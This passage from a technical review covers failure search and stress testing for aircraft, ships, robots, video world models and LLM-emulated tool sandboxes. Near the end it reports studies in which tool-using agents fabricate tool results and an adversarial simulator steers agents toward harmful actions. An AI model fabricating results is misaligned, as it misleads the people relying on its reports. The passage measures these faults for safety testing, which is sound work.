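The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who then obeyed the instruction to climb was climbing from below the other aircraft. The search also found failures in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Some of these exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate, which they do by exchanging messages in pairs. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages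 and the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

Given the same computing time on a laptop, plain sampling found no near mid-air collisions in the two-aircraft encounters. The 18% figure is the success rate of the search and is little use for estimating how often ACAS X fails, because Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions from a distribution that makes such collisions likely, and the adversary then chose the manoeuvres. In the other 82 encounters, it is unclear whether no collision was possible or the search missed one.

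Lee and colleagues also ran a differential version, which looks for paths on which one system fails and another does not. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds and rewards failure in only one of them. In each direction, they searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000 paths. ACAS X failed where its predecessor, TCAS, did not on 28 paths, and TCAS failed where ACAS X did not on 39. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that plain simulation also favours ACAS X. The plain simulations are much stronger evidence about the rates. Over 75 million simulated encounters, ACAS X lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision from 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The 28 ACAS X failures found by the search came from only ten starting positions, and such counts cannot be used to estimate these probabilities.

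### Which failures count as likely

Lee and colleagues note that the disturbance model p(x | s) can come from experts or from data. For the pedestrian test, Koren and colleagues wrote it by hand as a normal distribution under which pedestrians hold their course on average, and left a more realistic model to future work. The encounter model used for ACAS X was learned from data. In either case, the failure that the search reports as most likely depends on the disturbance model, so an error in the model can change the result.

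One error of this kind appeared in the aircraft study. In some of the collisions, a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues judge that such manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X issues traffic alerts well before its first instruction and a real pilot would therefore know about the other aircraft. The simulator left out the effect of these alerts.

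Errors in the other direction are harder to notice, because the search never returns the failure. Suppose the crossing robot can collide by route A in 1,000 equally likely ways, which differ only in the timing of the three faults, and by route B in ten equally likely ways. In the real world, each route A path then has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁹, and each route B path has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The most likely failure path is therefore a collision with the reversing van, which is 25 times as probable as any route A path. In the simulator, the van's movement has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. The search therefore returns one of the route A timings, which has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ in the simulator, and the engineers would work on the brakes and the camera.

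### The likeliest path and the total probability

Even with a perfect disturbance model, the most likely failure path may account for very little of the risk. Suppose that a policy can fail along one path with probability 10⁻⁸ and along 10,000 other paths with probability 10⁻⁹ each. Adaptive stress testing reports the single path first, because it is ten times as probable as any other. Together, the other paths have a probability of 10⁻⁵, which is 1,000 times that of the reported path. Repairing only the reported failure would therefore remove about 0.1% of the risk.

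*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the most likely failure gives a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This bounds the probability of each failing path, but bounding the total also requires the number of failing paths. In the example, 10,001 paths with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ each give a limit of about 10⁻⁴, ten times the actual total. When disturbances vary continuously, there are infinitely many paths and no such limit. The bound also assumes that the search has found the true maximum, and the paper warns that the search can settle on a local maximum.

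For continuous disturbances, the reported number is a probability density rather than a probability, so its size depends on the units. If the only disturbance is one acceleration per second, expressing it in metres per second squared instead of feet per second squared multiplies the density by 3.28 at every step, or by about 4 × 10²⁰ over 40 steps. Changing the units preserves the order of paths of equal length but can reverse the order of two paths of different lengths. The densities that Lee and colleagues give for their near mid-air collisions, which they treat as unnormalised measures of likelihood, range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake such values for evidence of exceptionally low risk.

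Collecting more paths from the same search hardly helps because, according to Lipkis and Agogino, the best results all become minor variations of a single failure as the search converges. They address this by using the adversary to guide sampling.

### Turning the adversary into a proposal

Lipkis and Agogino train an adversary π* that maps any state to the disturbance on the likeliest path to failure from there. Each training run begins from a different random starting state, so one adversary can learn several kinds of failure. They then build an importance-sampling proposal around it. At each step, the simulator draws an ordinary disturbance, and with probability 1 − ε the testers add the adversary's suggestion to it. If ordinary disturbances average zero, the proposal is

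q(x_t) = ε p(x_t) + (1 − ε) p(x_t − π*(s_t)).

The rollouts now scatter around the most likely failure instead of repeating it exactly. Importance-weighting the failures among them gives an estimate of the total failure probability.

Lipkis and Agogino chose a test problem simple enough that a formula gives the right answer. An aircraft approaches a runway slightly off the centre line, ten random gusts push it sideways, and it does nothing to correct its course. It fails if it arrives too far to the left or right, and the probability of failure is 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings to produce one failure. They trained the adversary on 25,000 landings and then sampled ten million more with ε = 0.05. Their estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low, with a standard deviation of 1.378 × 10⁻¹³.

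That standard deviation is 42% of the estimate, about the precision that plain sampling reaches after six failures. Plain sampling would need roughly 14 trillion landings to reach that precision, so the adversary reduced the work by a factor of about a million. The estimate is still rough, since zero is less than three standard deviations below it.

The problem was easy because it had ten steps, one disturbance per step and a smooth, symmetrical failure region. Lipkis and Agogino expect the estimates to get worse as rollouts get longer, because shifting the ordinary distribution then matches the ideal proposal less closely. Mixing at every step also limits the weights only loosely, to about 10¹³ here.

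The estimate also depends on the adversary's training. Lipkis and Agogino found that a partly trained adversary consistently produced underestimates, and they suggest treating these as lower limits at best. The adversary also learns only the most likely failure from each starting state, so the proposal may rarely sample the others.

### A recent test on ships

Recent work uses deep reinforcement learning to train adversaries that testers can reuse across many situations. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulator assembled from separate physical and control models. The adversary steers two other ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each, with the angle of each new leg limited to 30 degrees. It observes only part of the simulator's state,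 so it uses a recurrent neural network to retain information from earlier observations.

Over five training runs, the adversary caused a collision in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic cases. A version without recurrent memory reached 65.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Each run of the recurrent version took five to six days on 64 processor cores. Training and scoring used the same cases, so the results do not measure how well the adversary would do in unfamiliar traffic. The avoidance system was also easy to defeat because it responds to only one ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues knew about beforehand.

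In this study, a "likely" path is little more than a smooth one. The reward includes a hand-written penalty for large changes of angle between waypoints and a bonus for steering towards an interception, but no model of how real ships move. The 66.8% is how often a hostile pair of ships succeeds. Sitorus and colleagues do not estimate a failure probability.

They also tested the adversary on a modified avoidance system that turned to port instead of starboard. The collision rate fell from 68% to 19%. After another ten million training steps, split evenly between the two versions, the collision rate was 55% against either one. The drop to 19% was therefore largely due to the adversary having been trained against the old system. Testers who reused it without retraining could have mistaken the change of direction for a large improvement in safety.

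## Falsification search in generative simulators

Falsification searches for any violation of a requirement, regardless of its probability, and needs only a measure of how close each run came to one. It therefore suits generative simulators that produce convincing video or text but no usable probabilities. But the search can end at a violation that is possible only because of a flaw in the simulator.

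### Scoring how close a run came to failure

As Corso and colleagues explain, testers often write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the crossing robot, one requirement might be that it always stays at least half a metre from every vehicle. If d_t is the gap to the nearest vehicle at time t, in metres, the robustness score of a run is

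ρ = min_t (d_t − 0.5).

A positive score ρ means the run met the requirement, a negative score means it violated it, and the size gives the margin. Suppose the gap, measured once a second, is 6.0, 2.3, 0.9 and 3.1 metres. The smallest gap exceeds the required 0.5 metres by 0.4, so ρ = 0.4. If the brakes respond late and the third gap shrinks to 0.2 metres, ρ drops to −0.3. The robot has then violated the requirement without colliding, since a collision would score −0.5. A falsification search changes the disturbances to lower ρ and can stop as soon as ρ is negative.

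More complicated requirements combine such terms. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. The rule against near mid-air collisions, for instance, becomes

ρ = min_t max(h_t − 500, v_t − 100),

where h_t and v_t are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. Aircraft at the same altitude and 3,000 feet apart score 2,500 at that moment. They would score the same with 2,000 feet of vertical separation, so the score gives the search no reason to bring their altitudes together until they are close horizontally. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large values can dominate the robustness score in this way. Dividing each term by its range helps, but testers may not know the range in advance.

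Many optimisation methods can lower the score without access to the simulator's internals. If the simulator is differentiable, as neural networks generally are, testers can also calculate which small change to the disturbances would lower the score fastest. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, warn that such gradient searches typically return a single failure, which may be worse only than similar failures. They instead sample failures from a distribution that weighs probability against severity, much like the intermediate stages of bridge sampling. They also consider learned models of the whole system generally unsuitable for generating rare failures, because it is hard to include enough failures in the training data.

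### When the search finds nothing

A violation is a definite result about the simulator, because testers can replay it. If a search finds none, the simulator may contain no violations or the search may have missed them. The bound of 3/N for N clean runs does not apply to a search, because it holds only for independent runs drawn from the simulator's own distribution, and a search chooses each run based on earlier ones.

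Testers can instead measure how thoroughly they have covered the possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbances that contains no tested run. Dispersion becomes impractical for long runs because they include more disturbances. A grid with ten values per disturbance has 1,000 points for three disturbances and 10⁴⁰ points for forty. Covering the simulator's states may be easier, but many states are unreachable, so coverage may never get near 100%. Some testers therefore stop when further runs no longer increase coverage.

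Even complete coverage would rule out only the failures that the simulator can produce, so the crossing robot's route B would go unnoticed.

### Searching the noise of a video simulator

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, apply this kind of search to diffusion models that predict video from a robot's recent observations and planned actions. They use a deterministic version of the denoising process, so the initial noise fixes the whole video once the observations and actions are given. The noise is then the only disturbance, and the search works as follows:

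1. Draw the initial noise from a standard normal distribution and generate a video.
2. Ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, a yes-or-no question about the failure, such as whether coffee beans have spilled. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), using the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers.
3. Calculate how each element of the generated video would have to change to raise the score, and use this as the direction in which to change the noise.
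4. Add a correction from three penalties that keep the noise typical of a normal distribution, move the noise by at most one unit of length, and generate a new video.

After 10 or 20 rounds, the search returns the video with the highest score. If the vision-language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, the score is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. This serves as a robustness score with the sign reversed, but it has no physical unit. A score of zero means that the two answers are equally probable, whereas a robustness score of zero might mean that a robot is exactly half a metre from a car.

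Step 3 is a shortcut. The exact calculation would trace the effect of the noise through about 50 denoising steps, which takes too much memory for the driving simulator that Seo and colleagues used. They could run the exact calculation on a smaller simulator of a robot arm, but it failed to raise the score there, while the shortcut succeeded. They suspect it failed because numerical errors accumulate over the denoising steps. Even with the shortcut, a 20-round search in the driving simulator takes about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

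The search keeps the robot's actions fixed, so it tests a planned sequence of actions rather than a policy that reacts to new observations. For example, a steered video might show a car failing to slow down and hitting the crossing robot, even though the real policy might have detected the car in time and stopped the robot.

### High density and typical noise

Step 4 uses penalties where adaptive stress testing would use a log-likelihood. The density of a standard normal vector ε with D components is proportional to e^(−‖ε‖²/2), so it is highest when every component is zero. But ‖ε‖² is the sum of D squared components, and each square averages 1, so when D is large, almost every draw has a length close to √D. The driving simulator has D = 921,600, so its noise vectors have an average length of about 960, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

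The density at the zero vector is about e^460,800 times the density at an ordinary draw. Even so, a draw practically never lands near zero, because the region around zero has so little volume. Similarly, if a biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but 1,000 tosses almost always produce about 600 heads.

The typical set is the region where nearly all noise samples land. A search that rewarded high probability density would pull the noise out of this region and towards zero, where the denoising network has had almost no training. Seo and colleagues show that such noise can make generated people blur or turn into vehicles.

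The first penalty grows as the length of the noise vector moves away from √D. Noise of the right length can still contain patterns, so the second penalty randomly regroups the components into blocks and measures correlations within them. The third measures how evenly the energy is spread over coarse and fine spatial patterns, as it is in true random noise.

Noise that passes these tests can still lead to a very improbable failure. Suppose that moving the noise five units in one particular direction turns a safe crossing into a collision. The length of the noise vector rises from 960 to about 960.01, far too little for the first penalty to detect, and the other two may not detect the shift if it is spread over many components and frequencies. But a standard normal variable exceeds 5 only about three times in ten million draws. The penalties therefore help keep the video within what the simulator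 can produce, but they do not measure how often the simulator would produce it. The failure also has no importance weight, because the search moves the noise deliberately instead of drawing it from a known proposal.

### Results with known and unknown ground truth

Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a toy car with known dynamics. The car moves at a constant one metre per second and receives a steering command every 0.05 seconds, which it reverses with probability 0.2. It fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 centimetres. They trained a small video simulator on 4,000 random drives and then chose 5,000 new combinations of starting state and steering commands. For each combination, they ran the true dynamics 10,000 times and labelled a failure as possible if any run entered the circle.

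A network that estimated the distance to the circle replaced the vision-language model. The steered search detected most of the possible failures and rarely reported a failure for a combination labelled safe. Plain sampling missed many, even with ten videos per step. Without the penalties, the steered search often produced failures that the true dynamics did not. A separate measure of the generated frames' distance from the training data was 167 for ordinary videos, 172 for videos steered with the penalties and 697 for videos steered without them.

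The labels limit what this test can show about rare failures. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁵ has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 runs. The test would therefore usually label it impossible and treat a search's discovery of it as an error.

Seo and colleagues tested steering on six table-top robot-arm tasks, including stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans. They fine-tuned an existing simulator, Ctrl-World, on recordings of successes and failures, then gave it the opening images and recorded actions from 100 real failed attempts. People judged whether the generated videos showed a failure. Steering raised recall, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced, from 54% to 94%. The 54% recall without steering fits a wider tendency of video simulators to show success where the real robot failed.

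A method can achieve high recall by predicting failure everywhere, so it also has to be tested on attempts that succeeded. Steering produced failures for some of these attempts, but not all. Seo and colleagues argue that these failures are not necessarily false alarms, since a risky movement can succeed by luck, and that many of the flagged movements did look risky. The recordings are not enough to tell whether these failures were false alarms, because each shows only one outcome of one attempt.

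Some indirect evidence suggests that the flagged movements were worse. Seo and colleagues trained a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task and cut a demonstration's weight to a tenth if steering could turn it into a failure. In 20 trials per task, this policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained with equal weights. The comparison would have been more convincing with a third policy, trained with the same number of demonstrations down-weighted at random.

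### A simulator that could not show a collision

The most informative test for rare failures compared two versions of Vista, a driving simulator. The original had not been trained on any collision footage, and Seo and colleagues had fine-tuned the other on footage that included collisions. Even when they steered the original towards a collision, its videos matched the description less well than unsteered videos from the fine-tuned version. In one of the steered videos, the other car disappeared instead of crashing.

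Seo and colleagues see this as a strength of their method, because the search did not make the simulator generate an event outside its training. For a safety tester, it means that almost any car would pass a test in the original simulator. A sensible precaution is to first steer the simulator towards a failure known from real records. If it cannot reproduce that failure, finding no failures in a test is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

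The paper's notion of plausibility is explicitly "limited to what the WM [world model] supports", which need not be physically plausible. A simulator that already generates impossible motion will also do so when steered. Seo and colleagues add that the vision-language model's score can sometimes rise without a meaningful change in the video, so they used people or separate models to judge the results.

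They also describe the search as local. Two independent draws of the driving simulator's noise typically lie about 1,358 units apart. Each round moves the noise by at most one unit, so twenty rounds move it no more than about 20, and an unsuccessful search has explored only the area around its starting point. Restarting from many random draws would widen the search, but each restart would take half an hour.

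### Failures that belong to the simulator

A search can also appear to succeed by finding an input on which the simulator is wrong. The clearest measurements of this problem come from planning, where the search looks for successes rather than failures. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that try action sequences in a latent world model and keep those whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal. The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition, where a classifier can label an optimised pattern of coloured blocks as a cat.

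One task was to move through a door from one room to another. The planner used the cross-entropy method, sampling 300 action sequences per round and refitting to the best 30. After every round, Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the original environment, a conventional simulator. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the world model predicted that the plans kept improving. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

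This happens because the planner keeps candidates with a low predicted cost, which include both good candidates and ones whose cost the model underestimates. As the search goes on, the good candidates become harder to tell apart, and the choice between them depends more on the model's errors. After 10 rounds, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% after 20 rounds.

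The world model's predictions gave little sign that a plan would fail. Tian and colleagues tried to separate failing plans from successful ones with several scores computed from these predictions, including the predicted cost and the distance from the training data. The best reached 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted end of a failing plan usually looked as realistic as a recorded frame.

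The problem on this task was traced to an error in the data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and still had a normal validation loss, the usual measure of average prediction error. Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

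The same selection should occur with the sign reversed in falsification searches, which Tian and colleagues did not study. These searches keep the runs that look most dangerous, and some of those runs look dangerous only because the simulator is wrong.

Suppose the crossing robot's simulator has another flaw. When a pedestrian briefly blocks the camera, the approaching car occasionally reappears several metres closer and hits the robot. This has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per crossing, which adds only 0.03% to the simulated failure probability, so an estimate by importance sampling barely changes. Adaptive stress testing would still rank a collision on route A higher, because each timing there has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. Falsification ignores these probabilities, so if the score improves fastest towards the jumping car, the search may return that collision every time. The engineers could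 then spend weeks on a fault their robot does not have.

For planners, Tian and colleagues propose a consistency check. They train a small network to infer actions from consecutive states, apply it to a plan's predicted states, and penalise the plan if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. In the door task, the check raised the success rate at 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. It did not significantly improve the six combinations that rarely lost a solved problem, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

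A similar check might catch steered videos in which a robot does not move as commanded. It would not catch the jumping car, because the robot's own movement matches its commands. Testers have to reproduce such a failure on the robot, or in a simulator they trust more, to find out whether it is real.

### Language models that imitate tools and users

Developers of software agents have a similar problem. These agents are language models that act by calling tools such as e-mail or banking programs, and testing them on real accounts could do damage. A second language model can imitate the tools instead. It takes a tool's description and the agent's request, and writes a response that the tool might return. The second model is a learned simulator whose states and observations are text.

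Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, a system of this kind, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). It covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. An adversarial version of the simulator performed a form of falsification search by setting up circumstances in which the agent was likely to do harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found could really have happened. The models behind that figure are long out of date, but the check is still useful because it measures realism specifically among the failures that the search returned.

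More recent work mostly measures whether individual responses are right. *SynthTools* (2025) stress-tested simulated tools, including with invalid requests, and found 86% of the responses correct. The errors were concentrated in a minority of tools, since more than 89% of the tools made at most one error in eight to ten requests. If errors were independent, a run of ten such requests would be error-free only 22% of the time. A language model graded these responses, and it was right in 97% of 698 test cases with known answers.

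*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with the real ones. For each recorded use of a real tool, it reconstructs the data the tool held at the time, so that a missing user account, for example, does not count as a logic error. A basic simulator scored only 53.3% on F1, which combines precision and recall. It often rejected valid but complicated requests because it applied restrictions that the real tools do not have. The benchmark's own simulated tools, which run as program code, did much better.

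Restrictions that a simulator invents can distort a safety test in both directions. If a simulated bank wrongly refuses a legitimate payment, the agent may fail a task it would have completed in reality. The test also misses a failure that would have cost real money if the simulated bank blocks a payment to a fraudster that a real bank would have allowed.

Simulated users seem more reliable, at least in ordinary conversations. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that have to ask a user for information or decisions. In a manual review of its simulated user's responses, 4 of 312 (1.3%) were wrong. The same agent's completion rate on individual tasks varied modestly, from 39.2% to 44.5%, depending on which of three language models played the user.

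Most reported failures can be spurious even when the simulator's error rate over all responses is low. Suppose that an agent would really fail in 1% of runs, and that simulator errors cause a spurious failure in another 1%. The simulator then gives the right verdict in 99% of runs, but half of the reported failures are spurious. If the agent would really fail only once in 10,000 runs, about 99% of the reported failures are spurious. An adversarial search can make this worse, because it looks for anything that produces failures, including the simulator's errors.

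*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests language models as simulators. It uses 400 samples from 167 environments, and a program can check the answers. The samples are grouped by whether the action succeeds, how complicated the resulting state change is, and how many arguments the request has. A developer can therefore see whether a simulator is weak on the kind of request that matters for a given safety test.

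Testers can also run the same agent with simulated and real tools and compare its behaviour. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses this design to study fabrication, in which an agent reports a result from a tool that never returned one. Four OpenAI models performed the same 80 tasks in both settings, and the real tools were harmless ones such as web search and a calculator. The study used a margin of ten percentage points to judge whether the two settings were equivalent. That margin is reasonable for a common fault but far too wide for a rare one. Even if a model completed all 80 tasks without fabricating a result, by the rule of three its true fabrication rate could still be almost 4%.

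## What tests show about how learned simulators render failures

Robotics researchers test learned simulators by running the same policy, or the same actions, in the simulator and in a reference environment, which is either the real robot or a conventional physics simulator that they trust more. Most of these tests compare how often policies succeed, and the agreement is often close. The few that compare the failures themselves have shown large errors.

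### Agreement on success rates

Choromanski and colleagues checked their simulator against more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. They built it by fine-tuning Google's Veo 2 video model on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will show, given the current images and a planned sequence of robot poses. Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy then attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

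The testers measured how well the simulator ranked policies using the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they found the others that the simulator misordered relative to it and took the largest real difference in success rate from any of these. The score is the average of these differences over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores zero. If the simulator's only error is to swap two of eight policies whose real success rates are ten percentage points apart, the score is 2 × 0.10/8 = 0.025.

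Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo ranked the eight policies accurately in familiar scenes. They then tested the strongest policy in scenes changed by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Across these changes, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though both figures come from only a handful of conditions. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones in both tests, and the paper gives no summary figure for this absolute error. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose between two policies, but not to find out how often either would fail.

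Choromanski and colleagues also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. An image-editing model added hazards to pictures of the robot's table, and a language model kept only the scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another scene, it closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. The simulator can therefore reveal real faults, but these examples don't show how many it misses.

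According to the paper, contact with small objects is still a problem. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. In 2025, the system also could not yet generate consistent videos of a minute or longer.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report an absolute error in *DreamTrue*. They trained a simulator on robot recordings, then trained it further on altered movements, using a second model to penalise visible impossibilities such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it. The test used 240 action sequences from four policies, covering easy and hard versions of three tasks in the conventional simulator RoboTwin. People judged the predicted videos, and RoboTwin provided the true outcomes.

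Over the 24 combinations of task, version and policy, DreamTrue's success rates differed from the true rates by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline simulator. DreamTrue's rank correlation with the true rates was 0.937. The baseline did worst where policies usually failed, because it often showed missed grasps as successful.

DreamTrue had an average bias of 0.42 points and an absolute error of 7.08 points. The bias was smaller partly because errors cancelled. With ten action sequences per combination, the bias equals one extra success in 240, and the absolute error equals 17 outcomes in 240. The simulator must have shown a total of nine too many successes in some combinations and eight too few in others. The test was also easier than a full simulation because the policies never had to react to the generated video.

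Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, let the policies react and used real robots as the reference. For three policies on four tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.95. The straight line that best fitted the results was

simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 points.

According to this line, a policy that always fails on the real robot would succeed in about 10% of simulated runs. The figure was 18% before the developers added failed grasps to the training data. The line also implies that a policy that never fails on the real robot would fail in 7.5% of simulated runs. This second error matters more for estimating rare failures, because nearly all real runs succeed.

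Other simulators released in 2026 have even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 between its results for eight policies and a leaderboard of real-robot trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies from the same leaderboard, in a test that, like DreamTrue's, supplied the action sequences. *BWM* (2026) uses RoboTwin as the reference and reports 0.978 for its own simulator and 0.986 for an older one, Ctrl-World, over five policies. A high correlation means only that simulated and real success rates lie close to a straight line, so a simulator that halved every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

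### How, where and when policies fail

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators, including BWM and Ctrl-World, and got very different numbers. The correlation with success rates in RoboTwin, again the reference, was 0.039 for BWM and 0.173 for Ctrl-World. The best of the seven reached 0.597, and a second set of runs in RoboTwin itself reached 0.942.

The two results may differ partly because of how the correlation was calculated. Zhang and colleagues calculated it separately for each of 20 tasks and averaged the results. *BWM* appears to compare each policy's overall success rate, in which errors on different tasks can cancel out. The two tests also used different sets of policies and judges, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

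WorldFailBench has three tests, which cover why a failure happens, at what stage it happens, and what conditions cause it. For the first two, each policy attempted each task 50 times in the reference environment and 50 times in each learned simulator, from matching starting scenes. Two experts then labelled every failure. In RoboTwin, this meant 5,000 reference runs. The benchmark also covers a second conventional simulator, LIBERO, and a real humanoid robot.

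The test of reasons separates planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The simulators' average errors in the rates of these failures ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, while two sets of runs in the reference environment differed by 6.1 points. Even with the best simulator, a policy that really drops things in 30% of its runs might appear to do so in 14% or 46%. An engineer could easily conclude that the policy's planning needed work when the problem was its grip.

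The test of stages divides each task into steps and records where the decisive failure occurs. One policy, which had to arrange blocks by size, failed in the reference environment while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In the simulator DreamDojo, it failed at those steps in 6% and 46% of runs. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether policies that often fail at a given stage in the reference environment do so in simulation. The correlation ranged from −0.123 to 0.095 across the seven simulators, compared with 0.903 for repeated reference runs. The simulator with the best correlation on success rates had a correlation of 0.052 on this test.

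The third test is the closest to stress testing. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step in the reference environment. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with new random seeds. Each simulator ran the policy ten times under both conditions of every pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the success rate changed less in the simulator than in the reference environment.

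In one pair, a policy had to adjust a bottle. In the reference environment, the policy always succeeded when the bottle was at −60 degrees and always failed when it was at −80 degrees. From −60 to −80 degrees, the success rate rose in four of the seven simulators, stayed the same in one, and fell by 20 points in the other two.

The 95.2% overstates how one-sided the errors are, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large changes. When the real success rate falls from 100% to 0%, a simulator cannot exaggerate the change. But the errors still averaged 46 to 72 points, depending on the simulator and the kind of change, compared with at most 2 points for repeated reference runs.

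Searching for failures requires identifying which changes make the policy perform worse. For each kind of change, the best simulator identified which of two conditions was worse for the policy in 68.5% of pairs when the object's position changed, 75.8% when its size changed, and 59.0% when its orientation changed. No single simulator was best at all three. A stress test that relied on these simulators would often move away from the dangerous conditions.

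### Success where the robot should fail

One likely source of these errors is optimism, a simulator's tendency to show success where the real outcome is failure. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *MiraBench* for 12 video models and model versions. They took action sequences that a robot had used to complete a task and altered them in six ways that should cause failure, such as loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. For models that take written instructions, they described the mistake in words. Automated judges, checked against human labels, then decided whether the video still showed success.

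Nine of the twelve models rendered more than half of the failing actions as successes. The share of failures that a model correctly rendered as failures ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. These scores come in steps of about 2.6 points, which suggests around 40 test cases per model, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Further training on successful demonstrations can make a learned simulator worse at preserving failures even as its results on ordinary tasks improve. After such training for one humanoid robot, the smaller version of DreamDojo completed 92% of ordinary tasks, up from 14%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A larger version also improved greatly on ordinary tasks, but it preserved 12.8% of failures both before and after the training.

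Yang and colleagues assumed that the altered actions would fail and did not carry them out, so some of the predicted successes may have been correct.

### Training on verified failures

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same six kinds of alteration but checked the outcome of each. They divided successful demonstrations into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and altered only the actions from a chosen moment onward, with increasing severity. They ran every altered sequence from its original starting state, in the reference simulator LIBERO or on a real arm, and recorded whether the robot completed the task.

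Many altered actions were harmless. Of 1,680 test sequences for the LIBERO-Goal tasks, 484 failed and 1,196 succeeded. Even at the highest severity, only 158 of 336 failed. MiraBench used different robots and settings, so these figures can't be used to correct its scores, but they show that it isn't safe to assume an altered action will cause failure.

The main simulator tested was Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value for the task's expected success. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success, though they noted that the value is not a calibrated probability. By this measure, the released simulator predicted success for 79% of the verified failures.

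To repair it, they trained it further on the original data mixed with 242 verified failures and 580 altered sequences that had still succeeded. They did not change the network's design or training objective. A comparison model received the same number of training steps on the original data. The table lists the comparison model's result first and the repaired model's second. A false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

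| Task group | Optimism | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

All the added sequences came from LIBERO-Goal. The improvement was largest there, but some of it carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. The 30.2% figure is the best of four separate training runs. The worst was 43.0%, and the average was 38%.

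Optimism can't be judged alone. On LIBERO-10 it was only 2.5% because the simulator gave low values to nearly every sequence, successful or not. The values barely distinguished successes from failures, and retraining hardly changed this.

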